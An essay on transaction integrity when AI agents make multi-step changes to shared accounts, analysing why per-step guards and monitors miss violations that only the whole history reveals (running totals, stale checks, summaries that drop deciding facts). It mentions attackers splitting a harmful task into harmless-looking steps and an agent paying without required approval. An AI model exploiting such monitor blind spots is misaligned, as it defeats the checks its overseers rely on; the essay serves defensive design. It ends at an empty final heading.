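# Transaction integrity for multi-step actions by AI agents on shared accounts and databases

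## Transactions, shared state and the checks placed on agents

Transaction integrity is the requirement that a group of changes to shared records behaves as one change: all of it happens or none of it does, and the records still make sense afterwards. Banks and airlines have relied on this idea for decades, but it needs new attention now that firms let AI agents make such changes. An agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through other software and reads the result. An agent that pays a supplier may look up the invoice, read a balance, send the money and mark the invoice as settled, and most safeguards check those steps one at a time. Can a series of steps that each passed still fail to carry out the change the owner intended? And could anyone tell if the owner never wrote down what that change was? Answering these questions requires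 some terms, most of which database engineers had defined by the early 1980s.

### Tool calls and step checks

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that specifies an operation and its details, such as paying a supplier 3,000 from the Operations account. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns a result for the model to read. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents working in parallel, describes tool calls as the only way an agent can observe or change anything outside its own working text. Some calls only read data, while others write it. If an account is shared, meaning that several agents or people can write to it, the balance may have changed since an agent read it a minute ago.

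Most designers put the guard at the tool call, since every effect has to pass through one. A step check allows or refuses one agent action based on what is visible at that step. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a fairly standard version, in which the guard decides from the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the state visible before the action and the tool's formal description. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses more context. It sends each state-changing call to a second language model, which reads the whole conversation and either passes the call or blocks it with a note on what is missing. Read-only calls skip the check. Even so, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) surveys such safeguards and finds that they usually intervene only when the agent proposes an action.

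Step checks can test for many problems. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts the calls it refuses into five kinds: malformed calls; calls that don't fit the current state, such as cancelling a flight that has already left; calls made before a required earlier step; calls for which the caller lacks ownership, authority or consent; and calls that the policy rules out whatever the user agrees to, as with a non-refundable ticket. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, a language model acting as judge found a policy-breaking call in 9.7% of episodes when no guard was running, so these checks are worth keeping.

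### A firm with two accounts

Take a firm with two accounts, Operations and Reserve, each holding 20,000. Several agents and several people can pay from both. The firm has three rules:

- The two balances together must stay at or above 32,000.
- A single payment above 5,000 needs approval.
- Any payment that takes one supplier's total for the day above 6,000 needs approval.

With 40,000 in hand, the firm can therefore spend 8,000 before it reaches the floor.

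These rules differ in the information a step check needs. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, separate stateless policies, which need only the information that comes with the request, from stateful ones, which depend on facts that other operations keep changing. The 5,000 limit is stateless because the call includes the amount. The supplier's daily total and the floor are stateful, so checking them requires fetching the current figures. It is easy to attach a figure to the request, but Peng and Wu note that the policy engine then receives a value without controlling the record it came from.

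### One transfer, four properties

Suppose the firm moves 5,000 from Operations to Reserve. The computer does this in two writes, a subtraction and an addition. *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) uses such a transfer to set out the four properties that engineers still call ACID. Its sample program opens a transaction, debits one account, credits the other, adds a line to a history file and commits. If anything goes wrong before the commit, it restores the original state.

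If the power fails between the two writes, Operations stands at 15,000, Reserve is still at 20,000, and 5,000 is missing. *Atomicity* prevents this. On restart, the database undoes the half-finished transfer, so that either both writes happened or neither did. Haerder and Reuter also require that the user know which outcome occurred.

*Isolation* prevents others from seeing a partly completed transfer. Without it, a clerk who reads both balances between the writes sees 35,000 in total, and may refuse a 4,000 payment that the firm can easily afford. *Durability* means that once the system has reported the transfer as done, no later crash undoes it.

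*Consistency* requires that a transaction that completes normally leave the data in a legal state. Logs and locks can provide atomicity, isolation and durability for any transaction, but no general mechanism can determine which states are legal for a particular firm. Someone has to state the rule or write the transaction so that it follows the rule.

### Invariants, commit and serializability

Such a rule is an invariant: a condition on the shared data that must hold after every completed transaction. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, speaks of consistency constraints and means the same. Writing *O* and *R* for the two balances, the firm's floor is

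$$O + R \ge 32{,}000.$$

The invariant must hold "after every completed transaction" because a valid transfer can break it temporarily. When 9,000 moves from Operations to Reserve, the sum between the subtraction and the addition is 31,000, which is below the floor. A monitor that tested the floor after each write would raise a false alarm. Applying an invariant therefore requires knowing where the transaction ends.

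It ends at commit, the moment an effect becomes permanent or visible to others. In a database, commit is a definite instruction, and the system can abort and erase everything until that instruction runs. After that, Gray writes, only a further transaction can alter the effect: a firm that has underpaid someone runs another transaction to pay the difference. Gray calls this a compensating transaction. He uses the term "real actions" for those that nobody can undo, such as the actions of cash dispensers and airplane wings. A payment that has left for another firm's bank is much more like cash from a dispenser than a change to a database row. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition of commit to agents: an outside effect commits when the software dispatches it to the service, person or network address concerned, so an agent that pays three suppliers through three calls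 commits three times.

When several transactions run at once, they are serializable if the result is the same as running them one at a time in some order. Suppose one agent moves 5,000 from Operations to Reserve while another moves half of whatever Operations holds. If the fixed transfer goes first, the accounts end at 7,500 and 32,500; if it goes second, they end at 5,000 and 35,000. Serializability accepts either result. But suppose both agents read the Operations balance of 20,000 before either writes. The first sets Operations to 15,000, the second overwrites that with 10,000, and Reserve receives both transfers, ending at 35,000. The firm now has 45,000 on its books, which neither order could have produced. The floor still holds, so a test of that invariant would not detect the error.

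Comparing a result with every possible order soon becomes impractical, so databases use a stricter test, which Lyu and colleagues summarize. The test uses a graph with a point for each transaction. An arrow runs from one transaction to another if the second read what the first wrote, overwrote what the first wrote, or overwrote what the first had read. If the arrows never form a loop, the run is serializable. In the example, each agent overwrote a balance that the other had already read, so the arrows run both ways and form a loop.

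Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace serializability to a 1979 paper by Papadimitriou and describe it as the strongest form of isolation. Serializability is appealing because it lets programmers think about one transaction at a time. If every transaction preserves the invariants when run alone, then any number of transactions run one after another will also preserve them, and so will any serializable interleaving. This argument depends on somebody having marked where each transaction begins and ends, and on each transaction being correct by itself.

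### What changes when an agent does the work

In ordinary software, the programmer makes sure in advance that both premises hold. The code opens the transaction, runs a short sequence of operations and commits. Haerder and Reuter assumed that a transaction takes between 10 milliseconds and a second, and Gray described transactions that last "for a second or two". Many now take only milliseconds.

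An agent reads a balance through one call, reasons, and then writes through another. Yang and colleagues put the reasoning at seconds to minutes and the execution of a call at milliseconds. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) stresses that, during the reasoning, the data the agent read are not locked and are hard to recheck. Locking an account for ten milliseconds causes little disruption, but locking the Operations account while an agent reasons for three minutes blocks every other payment from it. Without the lock, other agents can change the data before the agent writes. Lyu and colleagues recorded a run in which two agents each did their own task faithfully, but together produced a result that doing the tasks one after the other, in either order, would not have given.

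The missing transaction boundary seems at least as important as the slowness, which gets most of the attention in this literature. According to Chen and colleagues, today's agent software typically treats each tool request as an independent operation, which it checks and executes directly before passing the result back to the model. The database behind the payment tool may well guarantee all four properties for each payment but none for the group, because it receives no indication that the payments belong together.

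Gray described the difficulty in 1981, using the example of a human travel agent. A customer asks for a trip, and the agent books flights, a car and a hotel. The customer thinks of this as a single transaction, but the airline and the hotel each treat their own booking as a complete transaction, which the agent cannot abort afterwards and can only cancel with another transaction. Gray conceded that the transaction concept as he had defined it "crumbles under this example". The customer's trip is an example of what the following sections call the intended transaction, which is the overall change that the account's owner or the user wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Several recent systems, including Cordon, are designed to restore the transaction boundary by treating an agent's whole task as one transaction, but they still need something to compare the task with.

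### Three meanings of integrity

A system's integrity can mean that its data obey their invariants, that every effect was authorized, or that the result is what the owner wanted. These conditions usually hold together, which may be why one word covers them, but in the firm's accounts any one can fail while the other two hold.

Each example starts with 20,000 in each of the two accounts. The owner tells an agent to pay two suppliers 4,500 each. Neither payment exceeds 5,000 and neither supplier's daily total exceeds 6,000, so the payments need no approval, and the agent does exactly what she asked. The combined balance falls to 31,000, which violates the invariant. The owner may have wanted to maintain the floor as well. But it may be a lender's condition, and if she would rather pay her suppliers today and argue with the bank tomorrow, the outcome is what she wanted.

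Now suppose she wants a single invoice of 5,500 paid, and the agent pays it without asking for the approval the second rule requires. The accounts hold 34,500, well above the floor, and the right supplier has received the right amount, so the only fault is the missing authorization.

In the last case, the agent pays a 3,000 invoice from Reserve. The account balances then sum to 37,000, and the payment is too small to need approval. But the owner was keeping Reserve whole for a tax bill and meant the money to come from Operations. She never said so, and no rule covers it. The payment would pass every check the firm has, and under the current rules it should.

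Haerder and Reuter used "consistency" to mean only that the data is legal, but some current usage is broader. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) rework the four database properties for agents, and their version of consistency covers policy violations, stale observations and divergence between the user's intent and the committed outcome. This broader meaning is a reasonable goal, but it combines a condition that a program can test with one that may be known only to the owner.

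### Clark and Wilson's older version of the problem

Accountants faced these problems long before there were AI agents. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) observed that most discussion of computer security was about keeping information secret, whereas a business keeping accounts is concerned first with whether the data are correct. They based their remedy on commercial practice. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held later that year, lists the parts of this remedy as well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

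A well-formed transaction is a fixed procedure that keeps the data valid, and people may change the data only by running one. In the firm, nobody could type a new balance into Operations. A clerk could only run the transfer procedure, which always subtracts an amount from one account and adds the same amount to another. Separation of duty means that nobody can complete a sensitive change alone, so the person who enters the 5,500 payment cannot also approve it. The audit trail lets someone reconstruct what happened.

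Well-formed transactions preserve the invariants, and separation of duty enforces authorization. The second person also provides some unreliable protection against actions the owner didn't want, since a colleague who reviews the 3,000 payment may happen to know about the tax bill.

Agents make both parts harder to rely on. The payment tool may be a well-formed procedure with carefully reviewed code, but the agent chooses its sequence of tool calls as it goes, the sequence varies from day to day, and nobody has reviewed it. A human clerk could also combine sound procedures into an unsound result, though more slowly and with colleagues nearby. If the approver is another agent running on the same model with the same instructions, it probably has no more information about the tax bill than the first agent had.

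## When checking every step is enough, and when it is not

A step check and the rule it serves take different inputs. Let $s_0$ be the state of the firm's records at the start, let $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$ be the actions in a history, and let $s_i$ be the state after action $a_i$. The step check takes one action, together with whatever part of the current state it can read, written $v(s_{i-1})$:

$$c\bigl(a_i,\, v(s_{i-1})\bigr) \in \{\text{allow},\ \text{refuse}\}.$$

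The intended property $P(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n)$ is true or false of the whole history of actions. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call a history locally authorized if every action passes its check in the state where the agent takes it. For some rules, a locally authorized history can't make $P$ false, and the proof is short.

### An induction over the steps

Take the firm's floor of 32,000, and suppose the payment tool allows a payment of $x$ only if

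$$O + R - x \ge 32{,}000.$$

The firm starts with 40,000, so the floor holds. Whenever the check allows a payment, the combined balance afterwards is exactly the number it has just tested, so the floor still holds after any number of payments, whichever agents make them. For example, a payment of 4,500 leaves 35,500. The check then refuses a second payment of 4,500, which would leave 31,000, but would allow one of 3,500.

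The same argument works for any invariant $I$. Writing $a(s)$ for the state that action $a$ produces from state $s$, it needs a good starting state, $I(s_0)$, and a guarantee about each step:

$$I(s)\ \text{ and }\ c(a, v(s)) = \text{allow} \;\Longrightarrow\; I(a(s)).$$

Three premises are at work here:

1. The check reads all the state that the rule depends on.
2. The check and the write happen as one indivisible operation, so the action applies to the same state that the check read.
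3. The rule is an invariant, and every step that the check allows preserves it.

*Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, automates this argument. The user states what must never happen, and a language model either drafts a proof by induction on the sequence of actions or proposes a sequence that breaks the rule. Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, rejects faulty drafts, so nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning. This helps because the policy in *Tether*'s experiments has 24 rules, plus allowlists and exemptions, and few people could check by eye that they fit together. But the theorem covers an abstract sequence of actions run one after another, and it assumes that nothing else changes the data between check and write.

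Even a perfect proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote, so it does not prevent the 3,000 payment from the owner's tax money.

### What happens without each premise

Suppose the check reads only the account that is paying. An agent pays 4,500 from Operations and then 4,500 from Reserve. Each account can cover its payment, so both pass, and the combined balance falls to 31,000. This can happen even when a single agent makes one payment at a time and the check's arithmetic is correct, because the check doesn't read the other account's balance. Permission may also depend on facts other than balances. *LEANGUARD* lists several, including what the agent has already shown the user and whether it has attempted the same operation before.

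A check that reads both balances can still fail if time passes between the check and the write. Suppose two agents each try to pay 4,500. Both checks read 40,000, compute 35,500, and pass. Both payments then go out, leaving 31,000 again. Peng and Wu present almost this case, with two agents transferring from different accounts of one team, as the smallest example of the failure. They require that an action commit only if the decision that allowed it is still justified. They also require that actions run concurrently whenever possible, which rules out simply locking the accounts around every check.

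The check must also take all its facts from the same moment. Suppose a buyer may order 50 units if the order plus existing exposure stays within a cap, with exposure at 20 and the cap at 100. If only exposure changes, rising to 45, the order still fits, at 95 against 100. If only the cap changes, falling to 80, the order also fits, at 70 against 80. If both change, the order is too large, at 95 against 80, but a gate that tests each new fact against the old value of the other approves it both times. This example is adapted from *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026), which uses an order of 60. An order that size already exceeds the cap of 100 when exposure rises, since 60 + 45 = 105, and a row in the paper's results wrongly records 60 + 45 ≤ 80 as true. The paper's point about joint checks still holds, but that row shouldn't count as evidence.

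Dropping the last premise creates a different problem. Suppose the agent moves 5,000 from Operations to Reserve with two calls, a withdrawal and a deposit, and the rule is that money leaving one account must arrive in the other. The check can read everything, and nobody else is working on the accounts. The withdrawal breaks the rule until the deposit restores it. If the check enforces the rule at every step, it blocks the withdrawal, which makes all transfers impossible. If it allows the withdrawal and the agent crashes before the deposit, 5,000 is missing even though no step was wrong.

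### Accuracy and memory

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Policy Violations* that when every step of a workflow passes its own check but the whole breaks the policy, no step-level monitor can detect the violation, however accurate it is. They describe four types of such violation, using worked examples rather than measurements. In the simplest, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day, which total $270 and exceed the daily limit.

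The claim is right for a monitor that receives only the current purchase. Two purchases of $90 are within the policy, so a monitor that makes no mistakes has to allow them. The third request is identical, and the monitor has no input that would distinguish it from the first two. A monitor with a better language model would read the same request more carefully but give the same answer.

But the monitor can easily catch the overspending if it also has the total spent so far that day. At the third request it adds 90 to 180, gets 270, and refuses. It still runs at the tool call and judges one action at a time. Kurady and colleagues would presumably not object. They define a step-level monitor as a function of the state at a single step, they write that a check which reaches back across steps is no longer local, and their own fix for overspending is a running total. So their claim is true, but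 mostly by definition, and guards at the tool call can still catch violations that build up over several steps if they have the right memory.

The general device is a history variable, an extra piece of state that records whatever the rule needs to know about the past. With it, a rule about the history becomes an invariant on the enlarged state, and the induction goes through as before. For the firm's rule on suppliers, the variable is the amount $T_k$ already paid to supplier $k$ that day. The check allows a payment of $x$ without approval only if

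$$T_k + x \le 6{,}000,$$

and each payment adds $x$ to $T_k$. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and shows that one counter per recipient and day is enough, provided that a trusted clock supplies the date.

Some rules depend on the order of earlier actions as well as their total. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that access control can remove a category of action but not a sequence of actions, and proposes judging each new action against the full path that led to it. In a refund example from *Sapien* (2026), another policy engine, the agent must first list the past week's transactions. It may then send money only to someone listed as a sender, and only in an amount that appears in the list. Nobody could write the permitted name and amount into the policy beforehand, because the agent only finds them during the task.

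Some experimental evidence supports adding memory. Pandey and colleagues ran a live agent 60 times on a task where individually permitted disclosures could together exceed the user's consent. The agent broke the consent rule in 22 runs. A guard that considered only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that considered the combination of disclosures eliminated the violations. This contrast matches the theory's prediction, but the experiment used one agent on a constructed task, so we can infer little from it about how often such failures occur in practice.

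However, storing the log isn't enough. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of enterprise agents whose risks depend on hidden state, includes a guard that reads the complete sequence of committed actions. The guard still missed violations because it did not reconstruct the specific facts the policy depended on. For example, calculating a supplier's daily total from a list of 40 payments requires knowing who the supplier is and adding up the right payments. Kurady and colleagues point out that if one company appears under two names, each name has its own total, and keeping a longer log doesn't help.

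The counter is also shared data, so if two agents both read $T_k = 0$ and each pays the supplier 3,500, both checks pass and the supplier receives 7,000 without approval. A history variable gives the check the input it was missing, but the check and the update still have to happen as a single atomic step.

### What a guard that can only refuse cannot enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what a guard could enforce if it had unlimited memory, nothing else competed for the data, and its only power were to stop a program that is about to break the policy. Such a guard can base its decision on what the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

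Schneider derives three conditions that a policy must meet. Whether a history complies must depend on that history alone. If a history violates the policy at some point, every continuation must violate it too, because the program might stop there and leave the violation uncorrected. Every violation must also occur within a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some specified bad thing never happens. The firm's floor and its rule on supplier totals are both safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012), summarizing the result, give access rules that depend on past actions as another example.

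"The transfer must be completed" fails the second condition. A withdrawal by itself violates the rule, but a withdrawal followed by a deposit satisfies it. Because the deposit might not follow, the guard would have to block the withdrawal to enforce the rule strictly, and that would also prevent valid transfers. If the guard allows the withdrawal and the agent then stops, there are no further calls to refuse, and refusing one wouldn't put the 5,000 into Reserve anyway.

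In Schneider's example, a guard can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except serve that customer. But it can't make the seller serve the customer, because the seller may do nothing.

Adding a deadline, such as "The deposit must arrive within 60 seconds", makes the requirement a safety property, since a violation is observable once the 60 seconds have passed. But the guard still can't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds, and notes that counting execution steps instead of seconds makes the rule enforceable. This wouldn't help the firm, because if the deposit must follow within ten steps, a guard can satisfy the rule by halting the agent after nine, with the 5,000 still missing.

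Ray extends the analysis to agents whose actions nobody can reverse. His gate must let every compliant history through unchanged and stop every violating one before the violation occurs. He proves that such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories its memory can recognize. It can't enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, for the same reason as with the transfer. Allowing the gate to rewrite actions as well as block them doesn't increase the set of properties it can enforce. The theorem also assumes that the gate's facts are correct. That is reasonable for a sum of money, but less so for whether an email contains personal information, because a fallible classifier has to judge that.

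The limit applies only if the guard must decide on each action immediately. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a guard that can hold an action back, let the program continue as though the action had happened, and release it later. Such a guard would hold the withdrawal until the deposit arrived and then release both. If the deposit never came, it would release neither, and Operations would still have its 5,000. The paper shows that this guard can enforce rules over whole transactions, including rules that are broken partway through a transaction but satisfied by its end. *Kairos* (2026) applies the idea to agents by staging their effects until a commit, and adds that checking at commit also has less overhead if violations are rare.

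A guard can't always hold actions back. Ligatti and colleagues note that it can't pretend to have sent an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue. Similarly, it can't hold back a payment if the agent needs the supplier's bank to confirm it before continuing. Ligatti and colleagues also require that doing nothing count as compliance. Their guard can therefore prevent the firm from ending up with half a transfer, but it can't ensure that the transfer the owner asked for takes place. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that in practice, successfully blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the task is completed safely.

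### Histories that look the same

Missing inputs and missing memory have a common structure, which Chen and colleagues set out in the paper on Cordon. A monitor $M$ never receives the full history $H$. It receives a projection of it, $\pi_M(H)$, which might be the text of one call, or the call and a balance, or the entire log. Now take a second history, $H'$, that differs from $H$ only in something the projection leaves out. Then

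$$\pi_M(H) = \pi_M(H'),$$

and Chen and colleagues call the two histories indistinguishable to $M$.

If $H$ breaks the rule and $H'$ does not, the monitor still has the same input in both cases, so it must either allow both and miss a violation or refuse both and raise a false alarm. For example, a monitor without a running total cannot distinguish the third $90 purchase from the first purchase of the day.

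He and Yu prove a version that covers randomized gates. They call two histories equivalent if, for every possible outcome of the gate's own coin tosses, it receives the same observations, messages, clock readings and database results in the same order. If an action is valid in one history and invalid in an equivalent one, their lemma states that a gate that never commits an invalid action has no chance of committing the valid one. To see why, suppose the gate sometimes commits in the valid history. Some coin tosses must lead it to commit, and with the same tosses in the invalid history it receives the same input, so it commits there too.

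The paper's seven assumptions include that every input reaches the agent through trusted software that records it, that every effect passes through a single gate, that everyone who writes to the data respects the same locks, and that a committed effect survives a failure. The positive guarantees depend on all of these. The negative result, the lemma, is much more robust because its proof doesn't rely on the locks or on durability and needs only two histories that the gate cannot tell apart. If a firm's staff sometimes edit balances without taking the lock, the guarantees no longer hold, but the limit shown by the lemma still applies.

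"No errors ever" is a severe standard, and most firms would accept an occasional mistake. But relaxing it doesn't gain much for histories that really are indistinguishable. Suppose the gate allows the action with probability $q$ whenever it receives this particular input. It then misses the invalid case with probability $q$ and wrongly refuses the valid case with probability $1 - q$:

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) + \Pr(\text{false alarm}) = q + (1 - q) = 1.$$

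Changing $q$ only exchanges one error for the other. A firm may reasonably prefer one end of the range, for instance when nearly all histories that look like this are valid and a mistake is easy to correct. In the more usual case, where the inputs are similar but not identical, Ray shows that the available information fixes the best achievable trade-off between misses and false blocks. A cleverer rule or a committee of models given the same input cannot improve on it, but more information can.

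So a designer whose guard keeps missing violations should check what the projection leaves out. Often it is a number the firm already has, such as a balance or a supplier's total, and adding it lets the guard tell the two histories apart. That won't work for the tax bill. Every balance, log entry and written rule can be the same whether the owner is keeping Reserve for her taxes or doesn't mind where the 3,000 comes from, so even a monitor that reads all the firm's records can't distinguish the two histories.

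Pandey and colleagues identify another case where a complete record of one history isn't enough to tell whether a rule was broken. They describe an assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose the same slots are free either way, but the assistant offers Tuesday if her Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Each offer truthfully names a free slot, but the difference between them leaks why she is busy on Monday. In accounts work, the same problem would arise with a rule that the size of a refund must not depend on the customer's postcode.

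Schneider's first condition excludes such rules, and Pandey and colleagues conclude from this that a monitor that examines one history at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. A violation is a difference between histories, so any single history complies. In their experiment, nine language models judging one action at a time almost always approved the steps of such a violation, but the same models flagged it when they received both histories together. A firm that wants to catch such violations has to compare runs or accept false alarms, for example by blocking every disclosure the assistant makes after reading the private calendar.

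## Violations in one agent's sequence with no one else acting

Suppose one agent makes all the firm's payments one morning, and nobody else touches the accounts. A supplier has sent three invoices for 2,500 each, and the agent pays them one after another. The payment tool compares each amount separately with the 5,000 limit, so all three pass. But the third payment raises the supplier's total for the day from 5,000 to 7,500, which required an approval that nobody gave.

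Nothing else went wrong that morning. The combined balance of 32,500 is above the floor, the invoices are genuine, the agent did what the owner asked, and no figure changed between a check and a write. The check did not catch the problem because it tests the amount of a single payment, while the rule applies to the supplier's total.

A reviewer who later examined the three payments one at a time wouldn't find a bad one either. Suppose the invoices were for 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000. Any two add up to less than 6,000, so the payment that needed approval is whichever one the agent made last.

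The running total described earlier fixes this check, but checks in other sequences lack something harder to supply. Kurady and colleagues describe four types of violation, which differ in what is missing and how to fix it.

The paper's worked examples come mostly from commercial insurance, and it also proposes an architecture for a detector. It reports no measurements, so it gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or estimate of how often such violations happen. It cites announcements by AIG and Allianz to show that insurers already use agents in this kind of work, but reports no violation from either company. Three of the four authors give addresses at runctrl.ai, apparently a company in this field, so they may have a commercial interest in the problem. The paper's distinctions are still useful because readers can test them by working through the examples.

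### A total that nobody keeps

The three $90 purchases against a daily limit of $250 are the paper's example of a *cumulative sum violation*. Detecting it requires the day's total, which no existing check tracks, so the repair is to add a check on that total.

The combined value can also come from a formula applied to different kinds of quantities. In another of the paper's examples, a loan applicant's income, requested amount and debt-to-income ratio each clear their own limits. A credit-risk score calculated from all three would be high enough to require a referral, but no component calculates it. To catch this, the new check needs the formula for the score as well as the inputs. Any such check must also link each event to the right person or firm, which is a separate problem.

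Bank regulation has long dealt with a deliberate version of this. Banks in the United States must report certain cash transactions, and a customer who wants to avoid a report can break one deposit into several smaller ones, none of which would give a bank clerk reason to object on its own. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal to cause a bank to fail to file a report, or to try to, "for the purpose of evading" the requirement.

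Unlike the firm's rule, the law depends on purpose. A shop that deposits its takings every evening might produce the same series of deposits as someone splitting up a large sum, but only the person splitting the sum breaks the law. The firm's 6,000 rule applies equally to three genuine invoices and to one invoice split into three. This makes the rule much easier to automate, but it also means that someone has to approve some innocent payments.

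The penalties for structuring also depend partly on a total over a fixed period. In FindLaw's copy of the section, the maximum prison sentence rises from five years to ten if the offence accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

Kurady and colleagues address violations that nobody intends, but attackers can exploit the same gap. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents will carry out a harmful task that an attacker has split into harmless-looking steps.

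### A limit checked too early

An insurer requires a manager to review any business with more than $250K of losses over the past five years before it gets a quote. The documents arrive one at a time. The first shows losses of $210K, so the check passes and the application goes to automatic quoting. A later document adds a claim of $75K. The step that reads it confirms that it has extracted the claim correctly and that the date falls within the five years. The losses now total $285K, but no step repeats the first check, so the insurer issues an automatic quote.

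Kurady and colleagues call this *threshold laundering*, although nobody in the example is trying to hide anything. This could also happen at the firm if an agent checked a 4,800 invoice against the 5,000 limit and then added 400 for freight before paying.

The insurer applies the right rule correctly, but only when the total is $210K. A later step raises the total to $285K without checking the rule. The fix is to rerun the existing check on the figures that the insurer is about to commit to. This takes one recalculation and one comparison, whereas catching a cumulative sum violation requires keeping a running total over the whole history.

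The insurer could move the check to immediately before the commit, when losses, premium and exposure are all final. Kurady and colleagues agree that a check at the end works for a single quantity, but argue that it fails for several because the quantities become final at different steps and no one position is late enough for all of them. The position immediately before the commit is late enough, however, and their own repair runs there. A better reason to keep the early check is that it avoids preparing an automatic quote for a business that a manager has to review anyway. The insurer can check early to choose the path and check again before committing.

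The paper's rule requires the referral before the quote, and its worked table treats the quote as the commit, but the text describes the repair as a second check before the insurance takes effect. If the insurer has already sent the customer a quote by then, the check will detect the violation but not prevent it.

### Judgment calls that add up

In *authority creep*, the steps change the number that determines who must review a case. The paper's example is an insurer that escalates any application with three or more material exceptions, meaning irregularities that could affect the decision. The first step finds four: an expired certificate, a mismatched property address, an unclassified past loss, and a floor area that differs between documents.

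Three later steps then shorten the list:

| Step | What it decides | Exceptions left |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize the property details | The two addresses belong to one property | 3 |
| Reconcile the loss records | The past loss duplicates a claim already on file | 2 |
| Classify discrepancies | The floor areas agree within a 5% tolerance | 1 |

The final step finds one exception, which is below the threshold of three, so it doesn't escalate. Any one of the three removals alone would have left three of the original four exceptions, still enough to escalate. The second removal to run takes the count below the threshold, but the schedule determines which removal that is, so it makes little sense to blame that step. Together, the steps determine who reviews the application, although none of them is authorized to do so.

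Whether the insurer has broken its policy depends on the kind of decision behind each removal. Kurady and colleagues distinguish correcting an error, where there is one right answer, from choosing between reasonable interpretations. Deleting a duplicate record that the software saved by accident is a correction, so it doesn't count as authority creep.

This distinction makes the paper's example less clear than it suggests. If two of the three removals were corrections, the application had only two real exceptions, and the insurer was right not to escalate it. For the example to show a violation, at least two of the removals must have been judgment calls. The paper argues this only for the floor area, where the policy supplies the 5% tolerance. The mechanism seems plausible to anyone who has seen problems dropped from a list before it reaches a manager, but it may be difficult to distinguish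 from ordinary data cleaning.

No evidence links the final count to the exceptions behind it. The fix is to trace the count back to the original exceptions and recount them under the policy's definition. Moving the escalation check later wouldn't help, because it already runs when the decision is made.

The recount works only if earlier steps kept a record of what they removed. If a step deletes an exception instead of marking it as resolved, no later check can recover it, and Kurady and colleagues accept that the violation is then undetectable. The recount also needs a judge, human or automated, to decide which exceptions are material. A language model similar to the one that dismissed the exceptions may well dismiss them again for the same reasons, so Kurady and colleagues require a judge that is independent of the workflow and works from the text of the policy.

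### Accurate summaries that lose the deciding facts

The fourth type, *context collapse*, affects what the final reviewer reads. An insurer's policy requires a person to review certain applications, and each application is too long for anyone to read in full. The original file contains five facts that together call for a referral:

- an ambiguous code for the type of business
- an unverified sprinkler certificate
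- a large past loss that is still under investigation
- a gap between the applicant's previous insurers
- pending litigation

One step combines the file with outside data and drops the sprinkler certificate, because the outside data already include a fire-protection rating. The next step condenses the file to the factors that set the price, omitting the gap and the litigation and listing the loss as $180K with no mention of the investigation. The last summary keeps only the ambiguous code, and the reviewer reads it carefully and approves the application.

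The paper scores each summary by how far it departs from its input. The three scores, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, are all within the tolerance, but the final file differs from the original by 0.19, which is enough to reverse the decision. These scores are illustrative, and the accompanying table doesn't quite match the narrative. It omits the business code from the facts that survive the second summary, then lists it as the only fact in the third.

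Each check compares a summary with the version just before it, so none compares the original file with the version the reviewer reads. The fix is to keep the original and make the decision again from it before committing. Kurady and colleagues admit that this takes nearly as much work as making the decision without automation.

This type has some experimental support. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models read 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies. The models judged each company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish, first from the full text and then from a summary about 4% as long. The judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings. When the models read the full text again instead, it changed for 7.0%, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect. For transcripts of earnings calls,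 the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

The summaries tended to keep the headline results and lose the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back into the summaries that had changed a judgment, the original judgment returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts. Lost context therefore seems to be an important cause of the changed judgments, though it leaves most of them unexplained.

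The experiment tested one summary at a time, so it doesn't show that small losses accumulate over a chain. One summary was often enough on its own to change the decision, and comparing the decisions before and after that step could have caught the change. The decision-makers were also models, and people might be better at noticing that a summary is missing something.

Asking the summarizing model to preserve caveats and comparisons reduced the changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2%, with far less computation than deciding every case twice. But that is still three times the rate from rereading the same full text. If two readings of the full text disagree 7% of the time, a detector that decides again from the original and compares the decisions will raise false alarms at roughly that rate, even when the summaries have lost nothing.

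### Agents that go beyond the task

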